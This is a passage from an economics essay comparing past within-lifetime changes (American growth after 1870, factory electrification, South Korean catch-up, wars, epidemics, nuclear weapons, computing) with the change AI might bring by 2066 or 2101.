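| Running water | Uncommon outside cities | 70% | Nearly all |
| Mechanical refrigerator | None | 44% | Nearly all |

The 3% figure is from David (1990), the economic historian Paul David's paper on the dynamo, and the 1940 figures are from the first national census of housing. Some households got these services later than the averages suggest. *Farmstead Economics*, a personal blog, describes grandparents in rural Ohio who still used an outdoor privy. The blogger was startled to learn from Gordon's book that 90% of households had running water and an indoor flush toilet by the late 1950s. Most of the households without them were in the rural South.

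Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 years in 1870 to about 71 in 1970. American infant deaths fell from about 100 per 1,000 births in 1915 to about 20 in 1970. Gordon attributes much of the improvement to clean water, refrigeration, food inspection and the disappearance of horses, since antibiotics came only after life expectancy had begun to rise quickly. He also writes that life expectancy rose three times as fast in the first half of the 20th century as in the second. Official figures of about 47 years in 1900, 68 in 1950 and 77 in 2000 put the ratio nearer two and a half, which still supports his point.

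His measure of working life is rougher. He classifies occupations as pleasant or unpleasant and finds that 87% of jobs were unpleasant in 1870 and 22% in 2010. He counts all farming and blue-collar work as unpleasant, though many farmers and carpenters would disagree.

### Changes that could happen only once

Many of these improvements had a natural limit. Once heating and air conditioning keep a house at 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year, nobody gains much from finer control. A country that has gone from 75% rural to 80% urban cannot do so again. Travel speed rose from 3 miles an hour on a horse-drawn omnibus in 1860 to 550 on a Boeing 707 in 1958, and Gordon notes that airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Concorde flew much faster between 1976 and 2003, but few people could afford a ticket.

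Flight is also a famous example of change within a lifetime. Roser points out in the Our World in Data article on the long run of technology that only 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the Moon landing, so the American born in 1890 could have seen both. But the example shows how fast engineering advanced more than how much daily life changed, because only twelve people walked on the Moon, between 1969 and 1972, while running water changed the routine of nearly every household.

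The limits that Gordon identifies are real, but each applies to only one kind of improvement. Someone in 1870 could have worked out that a room can only get so warm, but could hardly have predicted recorded music, radio or air travel. To predict slow progress in general, Gordon also needs to show that new kinds of improvement will be rarer or less important than the old ones. His evidence for that comes mainly from the record of computers since 1970, and it is weaker than his evidence about houses and horses.

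### The kitchen comparison

Daily life in the kitchen changed more between 1890 and 1970 than it has since. A cook from 1890 would need help with almost everything in a 1970 kitchen, with its hot running water, refrigerator, and stove that needed no wood or coal. According to Gordon, American homes by 1970 already had all the usual appliances except the microwave oven, so a cook from that year could start making dinner in a kitchen of today within minutes.

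Angus Maddison's estimates imply that American income per person rose about 4.4-fold between 1890 and 1970. In Gordon's series, it rose 5.6-fold between 1929 and 2007. The two series are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that income grew less in the later lifetime, even though the kitchen changed much less.

Part of the explanation is that national accounts leave out unpaid work. They never included the work of carrying 35 tons of water a year, so they did not record its end as a gain. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of Gordon's book notes that GDP also leaves out much of the fall in infant mortality that came from running water and sewers. In addition, a proportional measure treats every doubling alike. A family that adds a second bathroom may double its spending on plumbing, but the first bathroom made far more difference.

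The comparison is itself biased, however, because these inventions mattered most in kitchens. A typist from 1970 would find a modern office much stranger than a modern kitchen. New appliances also made housework much lighter without saving much time. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent more than 50 hours a week on housework in the 1960s, about as many as in the 1920s. They did more laundry and shopping, and they kept their homes to a higher standard.

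### Why factories took forty years to benefit

Electricity changed factories more slowly than inventors expected. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations at the start of the 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) used this history to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. Krugman (2026) observes in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* that people now apply the same history to AI.

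Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that factories had to rebuild. One steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. Electric power replaced this system in three stages.

1. From 1883, some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms.
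2. In the 1890s, new factories began to arrange their machines in groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors and about a mile of shafting. A department could now stop its machines while others kept running, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. Engineers called this group drive.
3. Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. A few innovative firms did this before 1900, but it became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

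Unit drive, in which each machine had its own electric motor, mattered most because it removed the overhead shafts. Managers could then place machines in the order in which the work moved, and cranes could carry material anywhere in the building. The price of power mattered little, since energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

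Firms could not get these gains just by buying motors. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and by 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Power companies had to offer cheap and reliable current. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and for 57% in 1919.

The old factories also still worked, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) argues that replacing them was unprofitable until the investment boom of the 1920s. The best designs were single-storey buildings laid out around the flow of materials, and owners could not easily convert an old mill into one. David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), adds that the country first needed enough architects and engineers with experience of the new methods.

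Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power by 1919 and about 78% in 1929. The effect on productivity came at the same time. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. David (2000) notes in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a cost-saving technology should add most to productivity growth after its adoption passes the halfway mark. If it spreads along an S-shaped curve, adoption is fastest near the middle, and later savings are a larger share of costs because costs have already fallen.

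Changes in the labor market were another common cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices within a decade, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganize and to keep experienced workers. David and Wright think that these changes and electrification strengthened each other, so it would be wrong to credit electric motors with the whole surge.

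David cites estimates he made with Moses Abramovitz for the whole economy. Adjusted for the quality of labour and capital, total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. In Gordon's book, it grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and roughly a third of that afterwards. Both sets of estimates show fast growth ending around 1970, but Gordon's figures suggest that it began later. Krugman points out that radical new technologies did not drive the postwar boom, which is consistent with Gordon's account that Americans were still benefiting from much older inventions through highways, appliances and air conditioning.

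Electric motors took a whole working life to spread through factories. Someone born in 1870 was 13 when a factory probably first used one and 59 when motors drove most factory machinery.

### A ceiling on growth at the frontier

Gordon also measured how fast income per person has grown in the leading economy, using Britain up to 1906 and the United States after that. Growth averaged 0.2% a year in the four centuries before 1700 and had reached a little over 1% by 1906. It peaked in the middle of the 20th century, when American income per person doubled in the 28 years from 1929 to 1957, a rate of 2.5% a year. The leading economy has never grown faster than that for long. An article on the Argentine news site Infobae says that if American growth rose above 2.5% while profits increased and wages stayed weak, it would be an early sign that AI was displacing workers.

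The ceiling applies to averages over decades, not to single years. American output per person grew by more than 15% in both 1941 and 1942, when war orders put idle workers and factories back to work, but a country can grow that way only until they are all in use.

At 2.5% a year, income rises 7.2-fold in 80 years. That is more than the American born in 1890 saw, but far less than explosive growth of 30% a year would produce. Anyone who forecasts explosive growth therefore has to explain why AI would remove a limit that held through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

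Still, seven centuries of data are weaker evidence of a limit than they appear, because the highest growth rate has risen before. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) cites research by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues that puts British growth at 0.2% a year from 1270 to 1700. An economist with those figures in 1700 could have concluded that 0.2% was the limit, but growth later reached 2.5%, more than twelve times that rate. A rise from 2.5% to 30% would be about as large in proportion. However, the first rise took roughly 250 years, so it is a much better precedent for growth exceeding 2.5% at some point than for growth reaching 30% within a decade or two.

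### Objections to Gordon, and his replies

Greenstein (2016), in his review of *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, admires the book's history but considers its forecast debatable. One objection to both is that official statistics may miss much of the value of new goods, especially free online services, so growth since 1970 may have been faster than it looks. Gordon answers in the book that statistics missed even more before 1970, when the new goods included clean water and electric light. This reply is persuasive about how the two periods compare, because the unmeasured gains since 1970 seem unlikely to be worth more than those from things like sewers and refrigerators. But the reply doesn't show that recent growth was slow in absolute terms.

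Other critics think Gordon underrates new technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, contrasted him with the more optimistic economist Erik Brynjolfsson in *No More Growth?* (2012). Its *Robert Gordon’s Cassandra World* (2014) accused him of a "long tradition of dismissing the potential of technology to drive productivity".

Gordon likes to answer such critics by asking audiences to choose between keeping running water and indoor toilets with the electronics of 2002, and having everything invented in the following decade but hauling their own water and using an outhouse. Audiences choose the toilets. The test is unfair because it compares one of the best inventions of a century with ten years of consumer electronics. Some people would find it harder to choose between running water and all the computing and medicine developed since 1970, especially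 those who need that medicine to stay alive.

Gordon's more serious reply is that he isn't predicting the end of innovation. He lists famous mistakes by pessimists, including an 1876 Western Union memo that dismissed the telephone, and by optimists, who in the late 1940s expected every family to own a vertical-take-off aircraft. He assumes that innovation continues at its pace of the two decades before 2007, but argues that six "headwinds", including an ageing population, stalled progress in education, inequality and debt, would still slow growth. In a scenario he calls a fantasy, growth falls back to 0.2% a year by 2100, when income is about twice its 2007 level.

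Robert Gordon answered his critics again in 2014 in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, where, according to ITIF, he called the idea of slower innovation "speculative". That seems right. He made his forecast of slower innovation before large language models came into use, and his account of 1870 to 1970 would stand even if the forecast failed.

### What AI would have to change by 2066 or 2101

Ordinary growth could match the rise in income. A 4.4-fold increase over 80 years requires growth of about 1.9% a year, which is the average Gordon gives for the United States from 1860 to 2007.

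Matching the change in daily life would be much harder. Life expectancy rose by about 26 years between 1870 and 1970. An equal gain now would raise American life expectancy from 79 to 105. Because so few babies now die, nearly all of that gain would have to come from adults living longer. The cure for cancer that Muehlhauser considered would add less than three years, so AI would probably have to help researchers slow ageing itself.

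At home, machines would have to cook, clean, do the laundry and look after frail relatives without supervision. An AGI that could do only non-physical work would not be enough without cheap, reliable robots. At work, the closest parallel to the decline of farm labour and domestic service would be the disappearance of most of today's jobs in offices, shops and hospitals.

AI could also bring as much change as the century from 1870 to 1970, but of quite different kinds. A cook from 2021 might find the kitchen of 2101 familiar and still not understand how the family earned its living, who taught the children or why the grandparents looked 40. For the adult born in 1986 to experience an equally large change, it would have to reach ordinary homes by 2066. Electric motors supplied half of factory power about 36 years after they were first used in a factory. If household robots became practical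 in 2035 and spread at that speed, they would reach half of homes in 2071, when the child born in 2021 would be 50 and the adult 85.

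## Catch-up growth, war, epidemics and nuclear weapons

The American born in 1890 lived in an economy at the technological frontier, where each improvement had to be invented first. Most people lived elsewhere, and for many of them the largest change of the 20th century was the arrival of several generations of foreign technology at once. For many others it was a war or an epidemic.

### A South Korean born in 1945 and a Chinese person born in 1955

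The South Korean was 5 when the Korean War began. The war killed at least a million civilians and pushed life expectancy below 50, according to Korea Exposé's *How Did South Korea Become So Rich?*. Asterisk's *Why Isn't the Whole World Rich?* describes the country in 1953 as almost entirely agrarian, with its Japanese-built infrastructure in ruins. Recovery was slow at first, although foreign grants, mostly American, came to about 14% of GDP over the following decade. In 1960, yearly output per person was about $80 at the prices of the time, according to Asia Society's *Population Change and Development in Korea*.

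South Korea's GDP per person then rose about 36-fold, from $1,038 in 1960 to $37,048 in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. The South Korean was 15 in 1960 and 79 in 2024. The GDP figures are World Bank data from *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

The Chinese person had a worse start. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the country quickly, led to a famine that killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961. China's total output fell by about a quarter from 1958 to 1961 in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China*. The Chinese person was 6 when output was at its lowest and 23 when the government began its market reforms in 1978.

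Estimates of how much richer China has become since then vary widely. The World Bank's series, in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China*, rises 54-fold, from $241 per person in 1960 to $13,122 in 2024. The Maddison Project shows a 12-fold rise from 1960 to 2018, and the six extra years explain only a little of the difference. Most of it arises because the Maddison Project uses the economist Harry Wu's estimates of Chinese growth, which are generally lower than the official ones. Our World in Data explains that the official growth rates imply implausibly low Chinese incomes in the early 1950s, well below subsistence. The smaller multiple is therefore probably closer to the truth.

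| | South Korea, then | South Korea, recently | China, then | China, recently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (Maddison Project, 2011 prices) | $1,548 (1960) | $37,928 (2018) | $1,057 (1960) | $13,102 (2018) |
| Life expectancy at birth | 54 (1960) | 84 (2024) | About 44 (1950) | About 78 |
| Workers in farming, forestry and fishing | 63% (1963) | About 5% | 84% (1952) | About 22% |
| People living in towns and cities | 28% (1960) | About 81% | 13% (1955) | 67% (2024) |
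| Adults unable to read | About 78% (1945) | A few per cent | About 80% (1949) | About 3% (2020) |

The South Korean life expectancies come from FRED's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for the Republic of Korea* and the Chinese ones from the United Nations. The other rows come mostly from national statistics, and the early literacy figures are rough official claims. Schooling in South Korea has also gone far beyond literacy, and about 70% of people aged 25 to 34 now have a college or university qualification, the highest share in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

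On the Maddison Project's figures, South Korean income per person rose about 25-fold between 1960 and 2018. By comparison, income per person rose about 45% over the lifetime of a Briton born in 1760 and 4.4-fold over that of an American born in 1890. South Korea was slightly poorer in 1960 than England was in 1661, but by 2018 its income per person had reached Britain's level, so it achieved in 58 years the growth that took the British about 350.

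That comparison is imperfect, because a South Korean teenager in 1960 did not live like an English one in 1661. Penicillin, radio and buses already existed by 1960, and life expectancy was far higher than in Stuart England at the same income. Even so, it is hard to find any large population whose circumstances changed more within one lifetime than South Koreans' did.

### Why copying is faster than inventing

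A country's income per person equals income at the frontier multiplied by the country's share of frontier income. Growth over a period therefore splits into two factors:

rise in income = rise at the frontier × rise in the country's share of it.

With the United States as the frontier, the Maddison Project's figures for 1960 to 2018 give the following split.

| | Rise at the frontier | Rise in the country's share | Total rise in income |
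|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3.1-fold | 8.0-fold (from 8.6% to 69%) | About 25-fold |
| China | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold (from 5.9% to 24%) | About 12-fold |

Most of South Koreans' gain came from catch-up, which has a limit. Catching up can multiply the income of a country that starts at 8.6% of the American level by at most about 12. After that, the country can grow only as fast as the frontier. South Korea's growth slowed as it caught up, averaging 8.2% a year from 1970 to 1990, 5.2% from 1990 to 2010 and 2.4% from 2010 to 2024. The last rate is just under the 2.5% that Gordon found to be the fastest sustained growth at the frontier.

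The car maker Hyundai shows how the copying worked. Thousands of people at the company had to learn how to make a product that already existed. Hyundai's first original model, the Pony, went on sale in the mid-1970s. It had an engine from Japan's Mitsubishi and a body by an Italian designer, and a British manager led its development. The company did not introduce an engine of its own design until 1991.

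Countries could also copy policy. South Korea and Taiwan borrowed from Japan's earlier programme of deliberate industrialization, as Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of South Korea* (2017) describes, and South Korea's military government began its drive for growth in 1962. Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?* reports that Taiwan's income per person rose 30-fold between 1950 and 2016, while the share of children who died before the age of five fell from 13% to 0.5%. But better methods make fast growth possible without guaranteeing it. Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo were about as poor as Taiwan in 1950 and had access to much the same technology, yet they are still among the poorest countries in the world.

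### What catch-up growth implies for AI

If AI produced a great many excellent new designs and methods, people would still have to build the factories, train the workers and pay for both. South Korea was in a similar position in 1970, because the designs already existed abroad and the country was short of nearly everything else. Its growth is some evidence of how fast an economy can grow when ideas are not the constraint. It grew about 8% a year over two decades, and 13% in its best year, 1973. Both rates are far below explosive growth of 30%.

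An economy with capable AI and robots might grow faster than South Korea did. South Korea had to raise and educate every new engineer, which takes more than twenty years, whereas a factory could make robots in weeks. But South Korean planners could look at Japan to see which industries to build next, and parents could see which skills would pay. No country has been through a transition to advanced AI, so there is no example to follow. I could only guess which of these two differences matters more, because the South Korean record doesn't show it.

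The social record is also mixed. South Korea went from mostly rural to mostly urban within one working life, and it became a stable democracy in 1987 after decades of mostly authoritarian rule. A society can evidently absorb a great deal of change. But about 40% of South Koreans over 65, who lived through one of the fastest rises in income ever recorded, live on less than half the median income, partly because the pension system came too late for them and their children moved away.

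South Korea also makes it harder to meet the record claim, that AI will bring more change within one lifetime than anyone in the past saw. Income per person rose 14% between 1953 and 1959 in FRED's *Purchasing Power Parity Converted GDP Per Capita (Chain Series)*. Combined with the World Bank's figures for later years, that makes the total rise since the war about 40-fold. To match it over 80 years, a frontier economy would have to grow by 4.7% a year, nearly twice the fastest rate that any has sustained. One decade of 30% growth and seventy years of 2% growth would exceed that, raising income about 55-fold (13.8 × 4.0).

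### The deadliest events in history

Income can also rise over a lifetime that includes a catastrophe. Muehlhauser wanted to know how bad a disaster would have to be to reverse the gains of the Industrial Revolution, so he catalogued the deadliest events that lasted three decades or less. These killed the largest shares of the world's population.

| Event | Years | Share of world population killed |
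|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 5.6% |
| Wars of the Xin dynasty, China | 9–24 | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty, China | 1635–1662 | 4.6% |
| First World War and 1918 influenza | 1914–1919 | 4.1% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% |

The 4.1% combines 0.8% for the war with 3.3% for the influenza, which the war made worse. Muehlhauser based his figures for wars and massacres on a book by Matthew White, a compiler of historical death tolls, after checking White's reasoning. He estimated the death tolls of epidemics himself because popular figures turned out to be unreliable. For example, Wikipedia listed up to 200 million deaths from the Black Death. He traced that number to a 1988 magazine article about fleas, which gave no source and had added together deaths from several plagues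 centuries apart.

The older entries are still very uncertain. Estimates for early China rest partly on censuses, and a census total can fall sharply just because officials stopped counting people.

None of these events changed the long-run course of human well-being on Muehlhauser's measures. Even the Second World War, which he thinks killed more people than any other event, is only a small kink in the curve of world population. A disaster that prevented an earlier industrial revolution would leave no visible bend in the data, but he doubts this happened, since historians think an industrial revolution needed several conditions at once. The ancient Greeks, for example, had a simple steam engine but did not industrialize.

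This is limited comfort about the future, because no event on the list killed more than 10% of humanity, and none since 1800 killed more than 5%. We can't tell from history what a deadlier event would do. Muehlhauser guesses that he would begin to worry seriously about a lasting reversal if about 15% of humanity died, which was 1.1 billion people when he wrote. He got the 15% by multiplying 4.1% by four and rounding down, and he calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. He adds that a worldwide dictatorship could do comparable damage with far fewer deaths.

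Ian Morris, whose estimates of energy use and war-making Muehlhauser relied on, told Rob Wiblin in *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion* that collapses have become larger and more abrupt over time, but recovery has become faster. States around the eastern Mediterranean took centuries to recover after about 1200 BC, while much of Europe rebuilt within a couple of decades of 1945. One reason past societies recovered, he says, is that no collapse has ever covered the whole planet, so undamaged places could always help. A disaster that struck everywhere at once would leave no such places.

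### Why survivors might disagree with the trend

World averages include people a disaster did not affect, so they understate the harm in the places worst affected. The Second World War killed 2.9% of humanity but about a sixth of Poland's population. The Black Death killed perhaps half the people in some Italian cities. A survivor in Florence in 1350 had probably lost a parent, spouse or child, along with the priest, the notary and many neighbours, and the later rise in wages did not undo those losses.

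Comparing the start of a life with its end can miss a disaster in between. A German and an American born in 1893 both turned 80 in 1973. In Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person rose 3.3-fold in Germany and 3.1-fold in the United States between 1913 and 1973, so by this measure the two lives look almost identical. But German income per person was only 6% higher in 1950 than in 1913, so nearly all the growth came after the German turned 57. Between 1913 and 1950, Germany lost two wars and went through hyperinflation, dictatorship, the bombing of its cities and the division of the country. Few Germans of that generation would have named a product of economic growth, such as the refrigerator, as the biggest change of their lives.

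Death tolls are also a poor measure of disruption. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of the world's population, which is far too few for Muehlhauser's list. Yet governments closed schools to more than a billion children, and for a few months the pandemic changed daily routines in more countries at once than any invention has.

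### Nuclear weapons

Within a few years, the atomic bomb greatly increased what states could destroy, but it left most people's daily routines unchanged. The Hiroshima bomb of August 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, more than a thousand times the weight of conventional bombs that the same aircraft could carry. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb more than three thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Throughout this period, an office worker in Chicago or Leeds could take the same train to the same job. The exceptions were the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Pacific islanders whom the United States moved off their atolls to test bombs, and some soldiers and uranium miners.

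People rank nuclear weapons very differently. Silver puts them on level 9 of his scale, beside agriculture, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare as the model of a change confined to one domain. Silver's ranking makes sense only if the danger of a disaster counts as a change even when the disaster has not happened.

In *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, Morris ranks nuclear war above climate change as the greatest threat to humanity. He thinks the remaining warheads could probably match the destruction of the Second World War in a single day, even after a 90% cut since the 1980s. (The Federation of American Scientists counts about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and 12,000 in 2025, so the cut is closer to 83%.) Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve after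 a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Critics think the study assumes too much smoke, but even a fifth of that toll would approach Muehlhauser's threshold.

A small yearly risk adds up over a life. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year and stays constant, the chance of at least one such war in 80 years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^80.

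With *p* at 0.1% this comes to about 8%, and with *p* at 0.5%, 33%. Nobody knows the true value, and it has surely varied, since President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. But people born in 1860 faced no such risk for most of their lives.

Nuclear weapons may also have affected daily life by helping to prevent a third world war. The great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since the Korean War, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in the 1980s that nuclear deterrence was one reason. The political scientist John Mueller replied that memories of two world wars would have been enough. If Gaddis is right, preventing another world war was the largest effect of nuclear weapons on ordinary people, but people would not see that effect by comparing their childhood with their old age.

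### Electricity too cheap to meter

People in the 1940s and 1950s also expected nuclear energy to transform ordinary life. In 1945 the science journalist David Dietz predicted cars that would run for a year on a pellet the size of a vitamin pill. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, wrote that energy might be free within a few decades.

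These forecasts started from the fact that a kilogram of uranium-235 can release as much heat as nearly 3,000 tonnes of coal. The bomb had also just shown that physicists could turn such a fact into a working device within a few years.

Nuclear power became a large industry. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen to about 9%. In the early 1970s American officials expected around 1,000 reactors in the United States by 2000, but the country ended up with about 100. Supporters of nuclear power blame the shortfall on excessive regulation, and opponents blame it on accidents and construction costs. France is a useful test because its government firmly backed reactors. They supplied more than 70% of the country's electricity by the end of the 1980s, but households still paid for it by the meter.

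The main mistake was about costs. Cheap fuel does little to reduce the cost of the power station, the lines and the staff, which make up most of the bill for nuclear electricity. A 1950 study led by the economists Sam Schurr and Jacob Marschak found that atomic power would probably add only modestly to national income, since energy was a small part of what most industries spent. Today Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so making it free would save them about as much as one ordinary year of growth brings. New uses for free power might be worth more than the saving, but they would need machines that also cost money.

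AI could escape this limit because wages are a much larger share of costs than electricity. Workers receive more than half of national income in most rich countries, so a technology that replaced most human work would affect far more of the economy than free power would have. But anyone using an AI system's abilities to predict how people will live has to account for the other costs, as Strauss should have.

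### Where a person lives, and whether losses and risks count

Whether AI is the largest change in the life of the child born in 2021 depends partly on her country. If she is Norwegian, ordinary growth of 2% a year would make people around her 4.9 times as rich by 2101, and AI would not need a very large effect to exceed that. If she is from Burundi, where Our World in Data finds that average income is less than a hundredth of Norway's, catching up as South Korea did would multiply the 4.9 by 8, making people around her 39 times as rich. She would see running water, electric light, hospitals and universities become ordinary within her life, and AI would need an extraordinary effect to matter more to her than those changes.

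Few poor countries have managed such a rise, however, and AI could make it easier or harder. A good AI tutor or doctor on a cheap phone might replace some of the schooling and medical care that South Korea spent decades building. But South Korea also grew richer by selling goods made with cheap labour, and cheap robots could prevent today's poor countries from doing the same.

Losses can change the answer for the adult born in 1986 too. If he lived in Mariupol, the Ukrainian city that Russian forces besieged and largely destroyed in 2022, what happened to him at 36 may remain the biggest change of his life, even if an AI boom makes him ten times richer by 2066.

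Risk is harder to rank because people can disagree about it even after the fact. Suppose AI brings a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people, and the catastrophe never comes. In 2101, someone who counts only events will say this danger changed nothing, while someone who counts the expected toll of 100 million deaths will rank it above the Second World War.

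## Computers, the internet and earlier forecasts of upheaval

For most people in rich countries who are now about 40, the largest technological change so far has been the spread of computers and the internet. Someone born in 1986 turned 7 the year the first popular web browser appeared, 18 the year Facebook launched and 21 the year Apple sold its first iPhone. To be the largest change of their lifetime, AI would have to have a greater effect than these technologies. People made sweeping forecasts about computing in the 1960s, the 1990s and the 2010s, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

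### What changed for someone born in 1986

Suppose he is American. The household figures below come from the Census Bureau, the smartphone figure from the Pew Research Center and the world figures from the International Telecommunication Union.

| | Mid-1980s | 2000 | Early 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| American households with a computer | 8% | 51% | 95%, counting smartphones |
| American households with internet access | Almost none | 42% | 90% |
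| American adults with a smartphone | None | None | About 90% |
| World population online | Almost none | 7% | About two-thirds |

By 2018 the average American spent 22.5 hours a week online (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019, *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*). The messaging service WhatsApp gained 1.5 billion users in nine years. A generation earlier, people paid by the minute to phone abroad, went to a library to look things up and watched whatever the broadcasters had scheduled. A quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and more than half did in 2003. By 2023 about 14% worked mainly from home, up from 3% in 1990, though that increase took a pandemic as well as the technology.

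His physical surroundings changed much less. The typical owner-occupied American house is about 40 years old, so it was built around the time he was born. The average trip to work took 22 minutes in 1990 and 27 in 2023, and about three-quarters of commuters drove alone in both 1990 and 2019. He may well fly on a Boeing 737, a model that entered service in 1968. Americans eat more chicken and less beef than in 1986, but he would have found a supermarket of that year easy to use.

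### Ten years of fast growth

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had bought computers for decades, yet output per hour was growing at little more than half its earlier postwar rate. Economists named this the Solow paradox. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still treated it as a puzzle with data up to 1997, though growth had begun to recover by then. *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* quotes Solow's remark because the same puzzle returned after 2005.

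*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) gives these growth rates for output per hour in American business outside farming. The doubling times follow from these rates.

| Period | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | 26 |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 54 |

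Growth in output per hour has since recovered to around 2% a year. The boom of 1995 to 2004 was large by the standards of the 1980s, but it only restored the pace of the 1950s and 1960s. Ten years of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been.

Computers did much to cause the boom. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) describes how firms from factory to shop used them to cut stock, waste and staff. Prices of computing equipment and software also fell by about 6% a year. By the mid-2000s firms had made the easy improvements, and these prices were falling by only 1% a year. About two-thirds of industries then slowed down. The slowdown began several years before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis can't have started it, though it may have prolonged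 it.

### Whether the statistics missed the growth

Some economists suspected that growth had never really slowed and that official statistics had missed the value of smartphones, search engines and social networks. Syverson worked out how much output would have to be missing. On his measure for the whole economy, productivity growth fell by 0.324 percentage points a quarter after 2004. Over the 43 quarters to late 2015 the loss compounds to

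1.00324^43 ≈ 1.15,

so GDP should have been 15% higher. That is $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 for every American. The missing value also has to be new. It isn't enough that people got a lot from the internet in 2015 without paying for it, since they got a lot from television without paying for it in 2004.

Syverson then made four checks, none of which he considers decisive alone:

- Productivity also slowed in other rich countries (Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, counts 29 of 30), and it slowed no less in countries that made or used little information technology.
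- The largest published estimate of the internet's unpaid value, which put a generous price on people's time online, came to less than a third of the missing sum.
- If the missing output came from digital industries, their true output per hour must have risen by 363% in 11 years.
- Total measured income had exceeded total measured output, as one would expect if firms were paying workers to make free products. But this gap opened in 1998, during the boom, and it reflected high profits rather than wages.

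Byrne and colleagues came to the same conclusion by correcting the statistics directly. They found many errors, but the errors were at least as large before 2004. Mobile phones, for example, entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their price had already fallen by some 80%. After the corrections, the slowdown in output per hour was slightly worse. They also argue that an evening on Facebook, like a game of football with one's children, has value but uses mainly the person's own time, and that GDP was never meant to include such activities.

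### What people would accept to go without

That evening still matters to someone who wants to know how much a life changed, whether or not it belongs in GDP. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers tried to put a price on it. They offered each American Facebook user in their study a choice between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in return for a single sum between $1 and $1,000. They carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

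They also surveyed a much larger sample about whole categories of service, this time without real payments. In 2017, the median respondent wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email, $3,648 for maps, $1,173 for video and $322 for social media.

These numbers are hard to take at face value. All eight categories in the survey add up to about $32,000, roughly the median American's income that year. Medians don't strictly add up in this way, and many people need email and search to do their jobs, so their answers probably include pay they expected to lose. The results also seem inconsistent, since a year without Facebook at $38 a month comes to more than $450, which is more than people wanted for giving up all social media. This may be because the Facebook sample contained only Facebook users and the other sample wasn't limited to them, but the gap gives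 some idea of how much the method can affect the answer.

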